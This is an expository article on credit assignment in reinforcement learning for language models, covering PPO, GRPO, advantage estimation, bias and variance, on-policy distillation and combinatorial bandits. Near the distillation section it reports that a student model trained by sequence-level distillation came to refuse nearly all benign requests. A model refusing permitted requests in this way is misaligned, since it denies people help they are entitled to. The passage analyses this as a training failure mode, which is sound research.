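# Coarse and fine credit assignment in learning from feedback

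## What granularity means in credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of estimating how much each decision contributed to an outcome. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to earn more of them. Rewards often arrive late and cover many decisions at once, so a learning method needs a rule for how finely to divide the credit. Granularity is the size of the unit that receives its own share, which can be a complete attempt at the task, a stretch of that attempt or a single action.

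A language model working as a coding agent might make ten tool calls, which are commands that read files, edit them or run programs, to fix a bug. The final check fails, and the agent receives a single score of zero. If it normally succeeds at this task half the time, that score is 0.5 below the expected score. The third call found the faulty function, which raised the chance of success to 80%. The seventh overwrote the wrong file, which cut the chance to 10%. The tenth submitted the patch, and the chance fell to zero. The other seven calls made no difference.

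If the credit goes to the whole attempt, all ten calls get −0.5, and the update makes every one of them less likely, including the third, which was the best. If it goes to each call, the third gets +0.3, the seventh −0.7, the tenth −0.1 and the rest 0, which still adds up to −0.5. Credit for each token (the words and word fragments a language model writes one at a time) divides the −0.7 further, and most of it goes to the tokens in the wrong file name.

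But the agent received only the zero, not the 80% or the 10%. Finer credit requires such numbers, which usually come from an estimate that may be wrong. Calculating the −0.5 requires only a few repeated attempts at the same task. It is also right on average, because over many attempts the good third call will appear more often in successes than in failures, though it can take a great many attempts to distinguish that pattern from noise.

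Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list six later definitions and find that all converge on Minsky's question. Minsky imagined a game of chess with a million decisions and asked whether each could take a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only in machines whose decisions were largely independent, and that such machines were weak problem solvers. He also warned against assigning credit too finely. A machine of Friedberg's generated random programs of 64 instructions and reinforced the individual instructions whenever a program worked, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky argued that credit for a working program could only go to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines.

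### The quantities in the update

The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation, or state, $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the neural network. One run of the policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, or episode, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, s_T, a_T, r_T)$, where the reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number that follows action $a_t$. The return is the total reward from some step onward:

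$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of distant rewards. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that language model training commonly sets $\gamma$ to 1 because every response ends. They describe the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as typically zero until the end of the response.

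Value is the return that the policy can expect from a state. The advantage of an action is how far it beats that expectation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a] - V(s)$$

In the bug-fixing attempt, the value was 0.5 before the third call and 0.8 after it, which gives the advantage of +0.3. Ma, Sun and colleagues show in *How Much, Then Where* (2026) that the change in value, plus any immediate reward, equals the advantage if the action can have only one result, and equals it on average otherwise.

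The policy gradient turns all this into a change of the network. With $J$ for the expected return,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Moving $\theta$ along the gradient of the log-probability makes the action more likely. The advantage multiplies this gradient, setting how far to move and whether to make the action more or less likely. Credit assignment determines this multiplier. REINFORCE, the oldest method, uses the raw return as the multiplier, so a return of zero produces no update. The learner can learn from a failure with zero return only if it compares that return with an expected one.

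### How PPO and GRPO fill in the multiplier

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which gets its expectation from a critic, a second model that learns to predict $V$. At each step PPO computes the surprise $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The advantage estimate adds up this surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights, $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the later ones count. PPO then trains several times on the same batch of trajectories. To keep the policy from changing too much on old data, it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the smaller of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ and the same product with $\rho_t$ held between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon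 = 0.2$, a typical setting, raising a good action's probability more than 20% above its old value doesn't increase the objective any further. In a language model the actions are tokens, so every token gets its own advantage even when the only reward comes after the last one.

GRPO drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons: the critic is typically another model about as large as the policy, and it has to be accurate at every token although usually only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

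$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of the attempt receives it. If half the group succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the failed bug fix gets −1 on each of its tokens and a successful one gets +1. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO: the advantage consists entirely of the comparison with siblings. When all the siblings do equally well or badly, the advantages collapse to zero and the group carries no learning signal, a limitation that *VeriGate* (2026) sets out to repair. Ten tool calls and a zero, in a group of nothing but zeros, leave the policy where it was.

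### Feedback, credit and the length of an action

"Fine-grained" can describe how finely the feedback arrives, how finely the learner assigns credit, or how short the agent's actions are. People confuse the three, partly because they often change at the same time.

The environment or the rater sets the granularity of feedback. A test suite that runs once at the end gives one number per trajectory, while a teacher who marks each line of a proof gives one per line. The learning algorithm sets the granularity of credit, which is the size of the unit whose actions all share one multiplier. Both can be coarse, as in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training on coding, tool-use and search tasks with one outcome reward per trajectory. That reward feeds GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also shares one advantage over the whole sequence. PPO with a final reward combines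 coarse feedback with credit for each token. GRPO can also use feedback for each step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a model scores each reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so all tokens within a step share one value. A learner can also lose the detail in fine feedback, for example by adding up the marks for ten tool calls and assigning the total to every call.

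The length of an action is a separate matter again. One can describe an agent as choosing tokens, or as choosing complete responses, each of which happens to contain a few hundred tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that, without discounting and with the same rewards and stopping rules, both descriptions give the same expected return, and that

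$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{response}) = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token}_i)$$

where each probability is conditional on everything that came before. So if the seventh call has a credit of −0.7, it makes no difference to the policy gradient whether the learner multiplies the whole response by −0.7 or multiplies each of its tokens by −0.7 and adds up. Calling a response "one action" changes nothing until somebody also changes the multipliers. (Differences do appear once the policy has moved and PPO-style ratios come in, because the ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios.) An action is longer in a more substantial sense when the agent commits to a course and makes no new decision until it has run. That restricts what the agent can do, whatever the credit scheme.

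Because the loss sums over tokens, long actions contribute more terms than short ones. Ma and colleagues give the example of a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 and a three-token action with a credit of 1.0. When the loss averages over all tokens alike, the long action contributes a total of 3.6 and the short one 3.0, which reverses their order by credit. Ma and colleagues instead average within each action before averaging across actions, so their method can train differently from one that assigns the same credit values but averages over all tokens.

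Splitting a score by criterion is independent of dividing credit over time. A rater can judge a patch separately for correctness and for economy, and both marks may cover the entire attempt. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) uses both divisions. It trains coding agents to solve the task and to use fewer tokens, and it builds the credit for economy from one part that covers the whole attempt and another for each response. It compares token use only among attempts with the same outcome, so that credit for economy isn't mixed with credit for success. Criteria can also differ in granularity. In the PPO setup that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a quality score comes once at the end, while a penalty for drifting from a reference model applies at every token.

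Pignatelli and colleagues set aside two other problems that are also called credit assignment. One is deciding which parameters of a network deserve credit, and the other is deciding which of several cooperating agents deserves it. Neither involves dividing a trajectory over time.

### The scale of units

Language model training has widened the gap between the coarsest and finest units. The *DeepSeekMath* runs capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical reasoning trajectory at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that use tools take 10 to more than 100 turns, each a complete model response followed by a reply from a tool, user or environment, and often total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

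Those totals overstate the credit problem somewhat, because the text that tools send back fills the context without being anything the policy chose. *FC-SWE* (2026) counts only what the model wrote: late in a GRPO run on software-engineering tasks, the average attempt had 60.4 turns and about 17,800 generated tokens, or just under 300 per turn. The limits that designers set are far looser. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) allows its coding agent 100 turns of up to 8,192 tokens each, more than six times what its context window of 131,072 tokens could hold. For an attempt like the average one in *FC-SWE*, the choice of unit means the following:

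| Unit | What it covers | Separate credit values |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The complete attempt | 1 |
| Turn | One model response, up to the next reply | About 60 |
| Segment | A run of consecutive tokens or actions between two chosen boundaries | Depends on the boundaries |
| Step | One line of reasoning or one tool call | At least 60, as a rule |
| Token | One word or word fragment | About 17,800 |

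The units in the middle rows of the table are less clearly defined than they look. "Step" means a single action in classical reinforcement learning, a line of derivation in work on mathematical reasoning, and sometimes a complete turn in work on agents. A turn can also contain several tool calls. In *SPROUT* (2026), a turn is one message containing some reasoning followed by a sequence of tool calls, and the boundaries lie only between turns. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its search agent made an average of 16.2 tool calls in evaluation, most of them in parallel, so the average number of turns must be lower. Similarly, the ten tool calls in the failed bug fix could have been made over ten turns or three.

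*VETTA* (2026) shows a trajectory in which both turns and the words within them receive credit. The agent plays ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and has to look at a book under a desk lamp. It succeeds in three turns, which receive advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. Within the second turn, where the agent picks up the book, the word "take" gets a correction of +0.180 and "from" gets one of −0.695. "From" still ends up with a positive credit of about 1.65, though less than its neighbors. It is hard to say whether "from" contributed less to the task than "take", and there is seldom anything to check word-level credit against.

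Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that the larger changes occur between turns. They examined a critic's predictions over 2,048 trajectories of a search agent, each about eight turns long. In the median case, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in predicted value within a trajectory. This supports treating the turn as a natural unit, at least in search, where each reply brings new information. But the result comes from a single training run, and the critic's predictions may differ from the true values. *GEAR* (2026) describes all such predefined units as useful approximations that are not necessarily right, and makes the boundaries depend on the model's own predictions after it has seen the answer.

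## Where the bias and the variance come from

In the failed bug fix, whole-trajectory credit gave −0.5 to all ten tool calls, although their advantages ranged from +0.3 to −0.7. Yet over many attempts, the same rule moves the policy in the right direction on average. Both can be true because the first observation is about the advantage of each particular action, while the second is about the policy gradient. An estimator's bias is the gap between its average and the quantity it should estimate, and more samples do not close that gap. Its variance is the spread of single estimates around their average, and averaging over more samples reduces its effect. Whether whole-trajectory credit is biased therefore depends on which of the two quantities it is meant to estimate.

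### Right for the gradient, wrong for the action

Statisticians call the gradient of an action's log-probability, $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the score. Its average over the policy's own choices is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

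So multiplying the score by a number that doesn't depend on the action contributes nothing on average. Rewards from earlier steps and the return expected before the action are both such numbers, so a learner can add them to the multiplier or subtract them without changing the average update. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six multipliers that all give the policy gradient on average, including the total reward of the trajectory and the exact advantage. They differ in variance, and the advantage gives close to the lowest possible.

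As an estimate of a single action's advantage, though, the total return is poor. Suppose that the only reward comes at the end, without discounting, and that the learner subtracts the value of the starting state. Among all attempts that reach state $s_t$ and take action $a_t$ there, the average multiplier is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_0 - V(s_0) \mid s_t, a_t] = A(s_t,a_t) + \big(V(s_t) - V(s_0)\big)$$

The tenth call of the bug fix submitted a patch that had a 10% chance of passing. Its advantage was −0.1, but its average multiplier was −0.5. The extra −0.4 came from the damage done by the seventh call. The same −0.4 would apply to any other tenth call, even a good one, so it cancels in the gradient on average, but in a single attempt neither it nor the luck in what happens afterward cancels.

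Coin flips show how large this noise gets. Let a policy make $H$ independent choices, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and let each choice pay its own value as a reward. Each has its own parameter $\theta_t$, the log-odds of choosing 1, which makes the score $a_t - \tfrac12$. The true gradient is 1/4 for every parameter. Whole-trajectory credit with a centered return (the total minus its average, $H/2$) gives parameter $t$ the update

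$$\left(a_t - \tfrac12\right)\sum_{k=1}^{H}\left(a_k - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac14 + \left(a_t - \tfrac12\right)\sum_{k \ne t}\left(a_k - \tfrac12\right)$$

The last term averages zero, so the update has the correct mean, 1/4. Its variance is $(H-1)/16$, all of it from the other flips. If the learner instead credits each flip with its own centered reward, the update is $(a_t - \tfrac12)^2$, which is always 1/4, so its variance is zero.

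With ten flips, the standard deviation under whole-trajectory credit is 0.75, three times the signal. Averaging over $n$ trajectories divides the variance by $n$, so it takes $H-1$ trajectories to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the signal. That is 9 trajectories for ten flips, and about 17,800 if there are as many flips as tokens in the average *FC-SWE* attempt. The second figure only illustrates the scaling, because tokens aren't independent coin flips and a policy often puts most of its probability on one token.

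### When fine credit has the wrong sign

Immediate rewards work as credit for the coin flips because no flip affects another. Take instead a coding agent that has two steps and gets one point for each test that starts to pass. Its first step can be a quick patch, which passes one test at once but leaves the code in a state where nothing further will pass. Or it can be a rewrite, which passes nothing yet and lets the second step pass three tests. The policy chooses either with probability one half. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of the quick patch, the score is +1/2 for the patch and −1/2 for the rewrite, and the average updates are

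$$\text{immediate reward: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)\cdot 0 = +\tfrac14$$

$$\text{full return: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)\cdot 3 = -\tfrac12$$

Crediting only the immediate reward makes the quick patch more likely, although the patch loses two points. After subtracting the average immediate reward of 0.5, the learner gets an estimate of exactly +1/4 from every attempt. The estimate has no variance but has the wrong sign, so more data does not help.

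The error comes from ignoring the future, which per-step credit doesn't have to do. The value is 2 at the start, 0 after the patch and 3 after the rewrite. Reward plus change in value gives the patch $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$ and the rewrite $0 + 3 - 2 = +1$, which is correct for both. Exact fine credit is unbiased. Bias enters when the learner replaces true values with an imperfect critic's predictions, rewards a proxy that only loosely tracks the real goal, or ignores consequences beyond some point (truncation).

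### Settings between the extremes

Some of the noise can be removed without adding bias. The first step is to drop the rewards that came before the action and keep only the reward-to-go, $\sum_{k \ge t} r_k$. In the coin-flip example, this lowers the variance for flip $t$ from $(H-1)/16$ to $(H-t)/16$, which halves it on average across flips. The change doesn't help a language model whose only reward comes at the end, because there are no earlier rewards to drop.

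Subtracting a baseline helps more. Without centering, the coin-flip variance under whole-trajectory credit is $(H^2 + H - 1)/16$, which is about 6.8 for ten flips against 0.56 with centering. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, prove that the baseline leaves the average gradient alone as long as it is independent of the response, given the prompt. The average reward of the other attempts at the same task qualifies. The average of the whole group, which GRPO subtracts, does not quite, since it includes the attempt's own reward. But the effect is only to multiply the update by $(G-1)/G$, or 63/64 in a group of 64, and the learning rate absorbs that factor. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a separate matter.)

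These methods still leave the noise from everything after the action. To reduce that, the learner has to stop watching the rewards at some point and let a critic $\hat V$ predict the rest. The $k$-step estimate of the advantage uses $k$ real rewards and then one prediction:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \left(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\right) + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The average of the $k$-step advantage estimate is off by $\gamma^k$ times the critic's average error at $s_{t+k}$. The critic's error at $s_t$ doesn't bias the policy gradient, because $\hat V(s_t)$ acts as a baseline. Increasing $k$ reduces the bias from the critic but raises the variance, because the estimate includes more random rewards.

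PPO's weighted sum of surprises, known as generalized advantage estimation (GAE), amounts to an average over all lengths:

$$\hat A_t^{\mathrm{GAE}} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat A_t^{(k)}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step surprise remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the surprises add up to the discounted return minus $\hat V(s_t)$, because the predictions in the middle cancel. TD($\lambda$), an older method, uses the same weights to learn values. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and Machado, 2024) proves that a weighted average of $n$-step returns of several lengths always has lower variance than a single $n$-step return that reduces the critic's error by the same factor per update.

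Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ limit how far ahead the estimate looks, but they affect bias differently. Schulman and colleagues point out that $\gamma < 1$ biases the gradient of the undiscounted return however good the critic is, while $\lambda < 1$ does so only if the critic is inaccurate. Accordingly, the best $\lambda$ in their experiments was lower than the best $\gamma$. They found the bias prohibitive at $\lambda = 0$. The best $\lambda$ was between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. For a robot learning to stand up, however, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well.

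Updating the critic too early can also do harm. If the learner fits the critic closely to a batch before computing the surprises on that batch, the surprises shrink. In the extreme case, they are all zero and the policy doesn't change. Schulman and colleagues therefore compute the advantages with the critic from before the update.

Because $\lambda$ counts actions, its meaning depends on the length of an action. Surprises much more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead have almost no weight. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, that is 20 steps. If the steps are turns, the final surprise of a 60-turn attempt reaches the first turn with a weight of about 5%. If the steps are tokens, the weight becomes negligible within a sentence or two, so credit for earlier tokens depends on the critic's value estimates.

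### How far ahead to look

The intuition that longer returns trade bias for variance is old. In *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (2000), Kearns and Singh turned it into a theorem. Their learner estimates the values of a policy that never changes. In each phase it draws $n$ new trajectories from every state and replaces its estimates with averages of $k$-step returns. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and $\Delta_t$ is the largest error over all states after phase $t$. With probability at least $1-q$,

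$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/q)}{n}} + \gamma^k \Delta_{t-1}$$

The first term is the variance, which grows with $k$ as more random rewards enter the average. The second is the bias that remains from the previous estimates, and it shrinks with $k$. For TD($\lambda$) the corresponding bound is

$$\Delta_t \le \min_k\left\{\frac{1-(\gamma\lambda)^k}{1-\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/q)}{n}} + \frac{(\gamma\lambda)^k}{1-\gamma\lambda}\right\} + \frac{(1-\lambda)\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\Delta_{t-1}$$

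Here $k$ is used only in the proof, which bounds the noise in the first $k$ rewards and uses a worst-case bound for the rest.

Iterating the first bound shows how it changes from phase to phase. In the setting that Kearns and Singh plot, with $n = 3000$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $q = 0.1$ and an initial error of 1, the bound after one phase is 0.76 for $k = 25$ and 0.95 for $k = 1$. The bound for $k = 25$ is by then close to its floor of 0.74. The bound for $k = 1$ falls more slowly, but it becomes the lower of the two in the seventh phase and levels off at 0.48. A larger $k$ therefore reduces the bound faster at first but leaves it higher in the end, so a schedule that starts with a large $k$ and reduces it should beat any fixed choice. Kearns and Singh confirmed this pattern in simulations of a ring of five states, averaged over 5,000 runs.

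The floor exists partly because each phase starts from new trajectories and uses the old ones only through the current estimates. A learner that pooled all its data could reduce the error of long returns further. The result also has limited implications for training a policy, because every policy update changes the values the critic is learning. Training may therefore never reach the late stage at which short returns have lower error.

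### What sampled values cost

A learner without a reliable critic can estimate the value of a point in an attempt by restoring the situation there, letting the policy finish the task several times and averaging the results. VinePPO does this for mathematical reasoning. *ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of one continuation, which is all an ordinary attempt provides, and the average of $n$ independent ones are both unbiased estimates of the value, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2/n$. Its own method, which trains agents to edit their working context, reduces variance by less than this because it also averages over branches that split off later. Those branches share some text after the point in question, so they are not independent.

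How many continuations does fine credit need? Assume a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, no discounting, and transitions that are deterministic, as they are when a language model simply adds tokens to a text. Divide the attempt into $K$ segments, with value $V_0 = p$ at the start, where $p$ is the success rate, and $V_K = R$ at the end, where $R$ is the result. The advantage of segment $k$ is the change $A_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$. Whatever happened before, this change averages zero, so the products of different segments' advantages also average zero, and

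$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[A_k^2] = \mathbb{E}\left[(V_K - V_0)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(R) = p(1-p)$$

The total doesn't depend on $K$. It depends only on how often the policy succeeds. Finer division spreads a fixed amount of squared advantage over more segments, so the average advantage shrinks. (Single attempts vary: the squared advantages in the bug fix add up to 0.59, although the average at a success rate of one half is 0.25.)

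Meanwhile the estimates get worse. The final value is known, which leaves $K$ boundaries to measure, counting the start. A budget of $N$ continuations buys $m = N/K$ at each. Every estimated advantage is the difference of two measured values, so its error has the variance

$$\frac{V_{k-1}(1-V_{k-1}) + V_k(1-V_k)}{m}$$

If the squared advantage is spread evenly over the segments, the average of $V_k(1-V_k)$ falls linearly from $p(1-p)$ at the start to zero at the end. The average error variance is then $p(1-p)K/N$, and the average squared advantage is $p(1-p)/K$. The ratio of average squared advantage to average error variance is therefore $N/K^2$, so keeping this ratio constant with ten times as many segments requires a hundred times as many continuations.

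For $N = 36$ and $p = 0.5$, the typical sizes (root mean squares) are:

| Segments | Continuations per boundary | Advantage | Error of sampled credit | Error of whole-trajectory credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the error when every segment receives $R - p$. With four segments, sampling reduces that error by more than half. With 36 segments, sampling leaves an error six times the size of the advantage, no smaller than with whole-trajectory credit, which needs no continuations. Matching the precision of the four-segment case would take 2,916 continuations, 81 at each boundary. Even 36 continuations take about as much computation as 20 complete new attempts if the boundaries are evenly spaced.

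The third call of the bug fix raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%. With nine continuations before the call and nine after, its measured advantage is +0.3 with a standard error of 0.21. With only one continuation before and one after, the measured advantage is zero half the time and −1 one time in ten. The average is still correct, so a learner with enough tasks would eventually learn the call's value.

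The even spread is an assumption. If the decisive step comes early, the later values are close to 0 or 1 and take few samples to estimate, but if it comes late, the error variance can nearly double. The position of the boundaries therefore matters as much as their number. Segment Policy Optimization, for example, estimates values only at the ends of longer segments.

### Distilling a teacher, token by token

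On-policy distillation is a recent case in which developers mostly choose the biased estimator. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model evaluates each token by how probable it would have found it. With $c_k$ for the text before token $y_k$, the reward is

$$r_k = \log \pi_T(y_k \mid c_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The rewards for a response add up to the log-ratio of its two probabilities. Maximizing their expected sum minimizes the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution over whole responses lies from the teacher's. The feedback is therefore as fine as it can be. What remains open is how much of the future to include in each token's credit:

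$$\hat g_\gamma = \sum_t \left(\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k\right) g_t$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the exact sequence-level gradient, and $\gamma = 0$ gives token-level distillation, which credits each token only with its own reward. Token-level distillation omits $\sum_t \sum_{k>t} r_k g_t$, whose average is generally not zero. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore warns against describing it as an unbiased sequence-level estimator. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) shows that, at each prefix the student reaches, the token-level update is instead an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

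Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses $\gamma = 0$. The company describes higher values as more mathematically correct but found that they did not improve performance. In one of its examples of token-level credit, a student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The tokens that begin the mistaken lines of thought get heavy penalties, but the wrong answer gets none, because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

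In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the preference for $\gamma = 0$ to variance. If every reward and every score is bounded, the variance for a response of $T$ tokens is at most of order $T^2$ at the token level and $T^4$ at the sequence level. Actual variances can grow far more slowly than these worst-case bounds. In the coin-flip example with centered returns, the variances of all $H$ updates add up to $H(H-1)/16$, which is quadratic. Fu and colleagues also trained a small network to move a point along a line in two mirror-image tasks, with five values of $\gamma$. In several runs, the gradient variance was ten to thousands of times higher when $\gamma$ was 0.75 or 1 than at the smaller values. At $\gamma = 0$ the point moved toward its targets, while at $\gamma = 1$ it often drifted away and settled in the wrong region.

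But variance may not be the whole explanation. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that sequence-level distillation can go wrong even with an exact gradient, which has no sampling noise. A token's sequence-level credit includes how closely student and teacher will agree afterward, given how the student writes now. The effect is the same as training on single tokens with a distorted teacher,

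$$\bar\pi_T(v \mid c) \propto \pi_T(v \mid c)\, e^{-D(c,v)}$$

where $D(c,v)$ is the divergence between the two models' continuations after token $v$. Strauss and colleagues call the resulting preference a future agreement bias. This is bias in the everyday sense of a tilt. The estimator is not biased, since the tilt belongs to the objective itself.

Strauss and colleagues give the example of a binary tree of depth $L$, in which the student has to go left at every level. The teacher goes left with near certainty, but chooses at random after a wrong first move. The untrained student always chooses at random, so the two agree perfectly after a wrong first move. In one experiment, the tree had 15 levels and the teacher's chance of a wrong move was 1 in 10,000. The teacher's preference for the correct first move then adds about 9.2 in log-probability in favor of that move, but the disagreement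 that follows it subtracts about 55 for an untrained student. The exact gradient therefore pushes the student toward the wrong first move. Strauss and colleagues prove that, if the teacher's error rate falls as $e^{-L}$, sequence-level training needs at least $\exp(\Omega(L^2))$ updates. Token-level training needs on the order of $L \ln L$ updates.

They found the same effect in language models. A student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 8 billion on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After sequence-level distillation, the student refused nearly all of them, whereas token-level distillation moved its refusal rates toward the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little on them. The drift that Fu and colleagues saw at $\gamma = 1$ might have a similar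 cause, since their experiment doesn't separate the effects of noise from those of a misleading objective.

Token-level credit can fail too. Fu and colleagues describe students that fall into repetition loops while the teacher keeps rating each repeated word as probable, because the earlier repetition makes it probable. Strauss and colleagues propose that future agreement explains repetitive text under sequence-level training. So we can't tell from repetition alone which kind of credit caused it.

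Looking ahead does not always hurt. When a task has several solutions and the student already continues one of them much as the teacher would, sequence-level credit can steer the student to that solution quickly. Token-level credit pushes it toward the solution the teacher favors, even if that one is harder to learn. Strauss and colleagues demonstrate this in a modified tree and in arithmetic. Whether a token's credit should include later tokens depends on whether the continuations on which the two models agree are also correct.

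## Bandits that see a total instead of its parts

In the coin-flip example, using a total added noise to a single update. Bandit theory measures how much that noise impairs learning over many updates. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and receives a reward after each choice. There is no sequence of states, so credit can only be divided among the parts of an action, if it has several.

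The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward that the learner misses by not having played the best fixed action from the start. Over $n$ rounds, with $a_t$ for the action in round $t$ and $r_t(a)$ for the reward that action $a$ would bring, it is

$$R_n = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^n r_t(a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^n r_t(a_t)\right]$$

Suppose a news page has five slots, with 20 candidate articles for each. An action is a complete page, so there are $20^5$, or 3.2 million, actions. Researchers call this problem a combinatorial bandit. The reward is the total number of clicks, summed over the articles in their slots. Each page uses $m = 5$ of the $d = 100$ possible slot-article pairs. After each visit, the learner sees either which of the five articles the visitor clicked (semi-bandit feedback) or only the total, such as two clicks (full-bandit feedback).

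When clicks are recorded separately for each article, the learner can assign credit by dividing each click by the probability that the article appeared, and giving articles that didn't appear a zero. An article that appears in a tenth of all visits gets a credit of 10 for each click, so its credit averaged over all visits comes out to its true click rate. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) uses the same estimate for losses and derives a regret of at most $\sqrt{2mdn\ln(d/m)}$.

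A learner that sees only a page's total reward has to estimate each article's reward by comparing pages that share some articles and differ in others. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) gives an efficient way to do this, but every comparison includes the noise of the whole page.

### The price of a total

The following bounds assume that every page has exactly $m$ articles, that each article's reward is between 0 and 1, and that a page's reward is the sum of its articles' rewards. The bounds hold even if an adversary picks the rewards, and they are for the hardest set of allowed pages. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

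| What the learner sees after each visit | Order of the regret | Five slots, 100 pairs, a million visits |
|---|---|---|
| The reward of every article, on the page or not (full information) | $m\sqrt{n}$ | 5,000 |
| The reward of each article on the page (semi-bandit) | $\sqrt{mdn}$ | 22,000 |
| The total (full-bandit) | $m^{3/2}\sqrt{dn}$ | 112,000 |

The semi-bandit rate comes from Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2013), who removed the logarithm from the upper bound in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, so that it matched the lower bound. For full-bandit feedback, they showed only that the best achievable regret lies between $m\sqrt{dn}$ and $m^{3/2}\sqrt{dn\log(d/m)}$, and they conjectured that the lower bound was right. Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2017) disproved the conjecture in *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization*. A learner that sees only the total can therefore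 have up to $m$ times as much regret as one that sees the parts. Since the average regret per visit falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, it can need $m^2$ times as many visits to reach the same average, or 25 times as many for five slots.

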